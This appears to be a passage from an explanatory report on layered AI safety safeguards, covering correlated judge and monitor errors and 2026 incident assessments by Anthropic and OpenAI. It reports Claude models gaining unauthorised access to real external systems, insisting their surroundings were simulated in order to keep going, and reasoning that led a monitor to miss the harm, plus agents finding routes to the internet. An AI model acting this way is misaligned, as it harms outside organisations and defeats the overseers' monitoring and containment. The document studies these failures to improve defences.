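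The risk is greater when the same judge model also checks the outputs of the running product. Suppose a developer uses one model to remove dangerous documents, reward refusals during training and check outputs, and this model fails to recognise 2 in 100 dangerous subjects. It would miss the same subject at all three stages 2 times in 100. Three independent judges with the same error rate would all miss it only 8 times in a million, so a miss at all three stages is 2,500 times as likely with a single judge.

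Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. The monitor would catch 98% of dangerous subjects chosen at random, but the filter has removed the subjects that the judge recognises, so the dangerous ones left in the training data are mostly those the monitor will miss. If the developer uses the judge to choose the test subjects, the monitor will appear perfect.

A judge from another model family would help only partly, because models from different families also make correlated errors. The developer could instead have biologists write part of the list of dangerous subjects and check a random sample of the documents the filter kept. The biologists will miss some dangerous material too, but probably not all of the same material that the models miss.

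### A wrong setting and a trained disposition

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which several layers failed to protect outsiders. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had intentionally run them without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests. With the classifiers off and the isolation broken, alignment training was the only remaining layer that could prevent harm.

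It did not prevent the incidents, which the assessment links to two dispositions. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but when the investigators reran it from that point, it backed away only about 5.5% of the time.

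Either working isolation or better model behaviour would have prevented the incidents, but the two protections were not independent. The failure of isolation created the conditions in which the models' behaviour was a weak protection. The configuration mistake that opened the connection also made the instructions false, which gave the models mixed signals about whether anything was real. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with such mixed signals and no solution within its permitted scope.

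The probability that both safeguards fail is the rate at which isolation fails multiplied by the rate at which the model misbehaves once isolation has failed. Suppose isolation fails in 1 test in 1,000 and a model misbehaves seriously in 1 ordinary task in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one in a million. But when Anthropic simulated the scenario in which isolation has failed, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, which would make the joint probability about 8 in 10,000, or 820 times as high. The 82% is probably too high for this purpose, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, but even 10% would make the one-in-a-million estimate too low by a factor of 100. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had rates of 31% and 33%.

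Training may have contributed in two ways. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one when unsure. The company had also trained a version of Claude Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, but it released a version trained without those tasks, which staff found more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, training on a broader set of such tasks lowered the median score for biased reasoning to 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

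The investigators also tested which existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents they studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which can end a session | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode, which checks each action in advance | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
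| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged it, probably only because the model had noted the harm |

The offline monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would probably have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. This is a cascading failure, in which the model's mistake passes to the monitor through its input. The model and the monitor belong to the same family, but the experiment did not test whether that contributed to the failure.

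Removing the reasoning every time would not solve the problem. In the research model's case, the monitor probably caught the incident only because the model had written in its reasoning that it was causing harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

The table also contains the assessment's best evidence for using several layers. Auto mode did badly on the research model and the offline monitor did badly on Claude Mythos 5, but for each incident, at least one of the two safeguards would probably have caught it. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the offline monitor could only have reported the harm, not prevented it.

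The cyber classifiers alone could apparently have prevented all three incidents, but they would also have blocked the tests, since attacking a practice target is the kind of activity they are meant to stop. A safeguard that people must switch off for an activity gives no protection during it. ISO requires redundant elements to be available when needed, so such a safeguard cannot be part of a decomposition for that activity, however well it works elsewhere.

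### How developers argue for their layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a defence-in-depth strategy that uses alignment, isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects another to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert people in time to intervene. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the strategy in more detail.

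OpenAI relies on different safety layers as a model moves towards release. During research, when the company knows least about the model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When employees begin to use the model for ordinary work outside isolation, alignment, classifiers and monitoring matter more. After public release, the company also investigates suspicious accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. The model must pass a safety review before each move.

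There is a good case for this approach because OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm, and an incident in July 2026 showed that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model. A second layer still helps when failures are partly correlated. Monitoring can also reveal a fault while the damage is still small. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had found a limited route to the internet.

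A person began to investigate three minutes after detection, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours after that. A monitor with such a delay could not prevent a harm that takes ten minutes, so it could not meet the safety goal alone. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if the control becomes unavailable. This is sound engineering by the standards of ISO 26262, because the control's most obvious failure leads to a safe state.

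The July incident shows why the parts that layers share need attention. The models used one internal service, meant for fetching software components, both to reach the internet and to exchange messages between agents that should have been kept apart. Two nominally separate barriers therefore depended on the same service. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two layers that it describes as independent.

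Monitoring and alignment are harder to separate. OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor, and notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Training that changes what a model writes could therefore make an unchanged monitor less effective.

A full argument about such dependencies would belong in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges with each level of capability. It offers initial guidelines for technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

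Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. She argues that companies do not make structured claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the alignment tests. Anthropic's experience with near-copies of its blackmail test supports this last point.

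Outside assessors can help find shared weaknesses. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors' independence from OpenAI makes the evaluation more credible, but it does not make the layers independent of one another. To check whether they are, developers could apply Ghanem's test to pairs of layers, starting by measuring the share of a model's real misbehaviour that its monitor misses.

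Developers need this evidence most when they relax one layer because another is in place. For example, models ran without cyber safeguards in a test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models that way.
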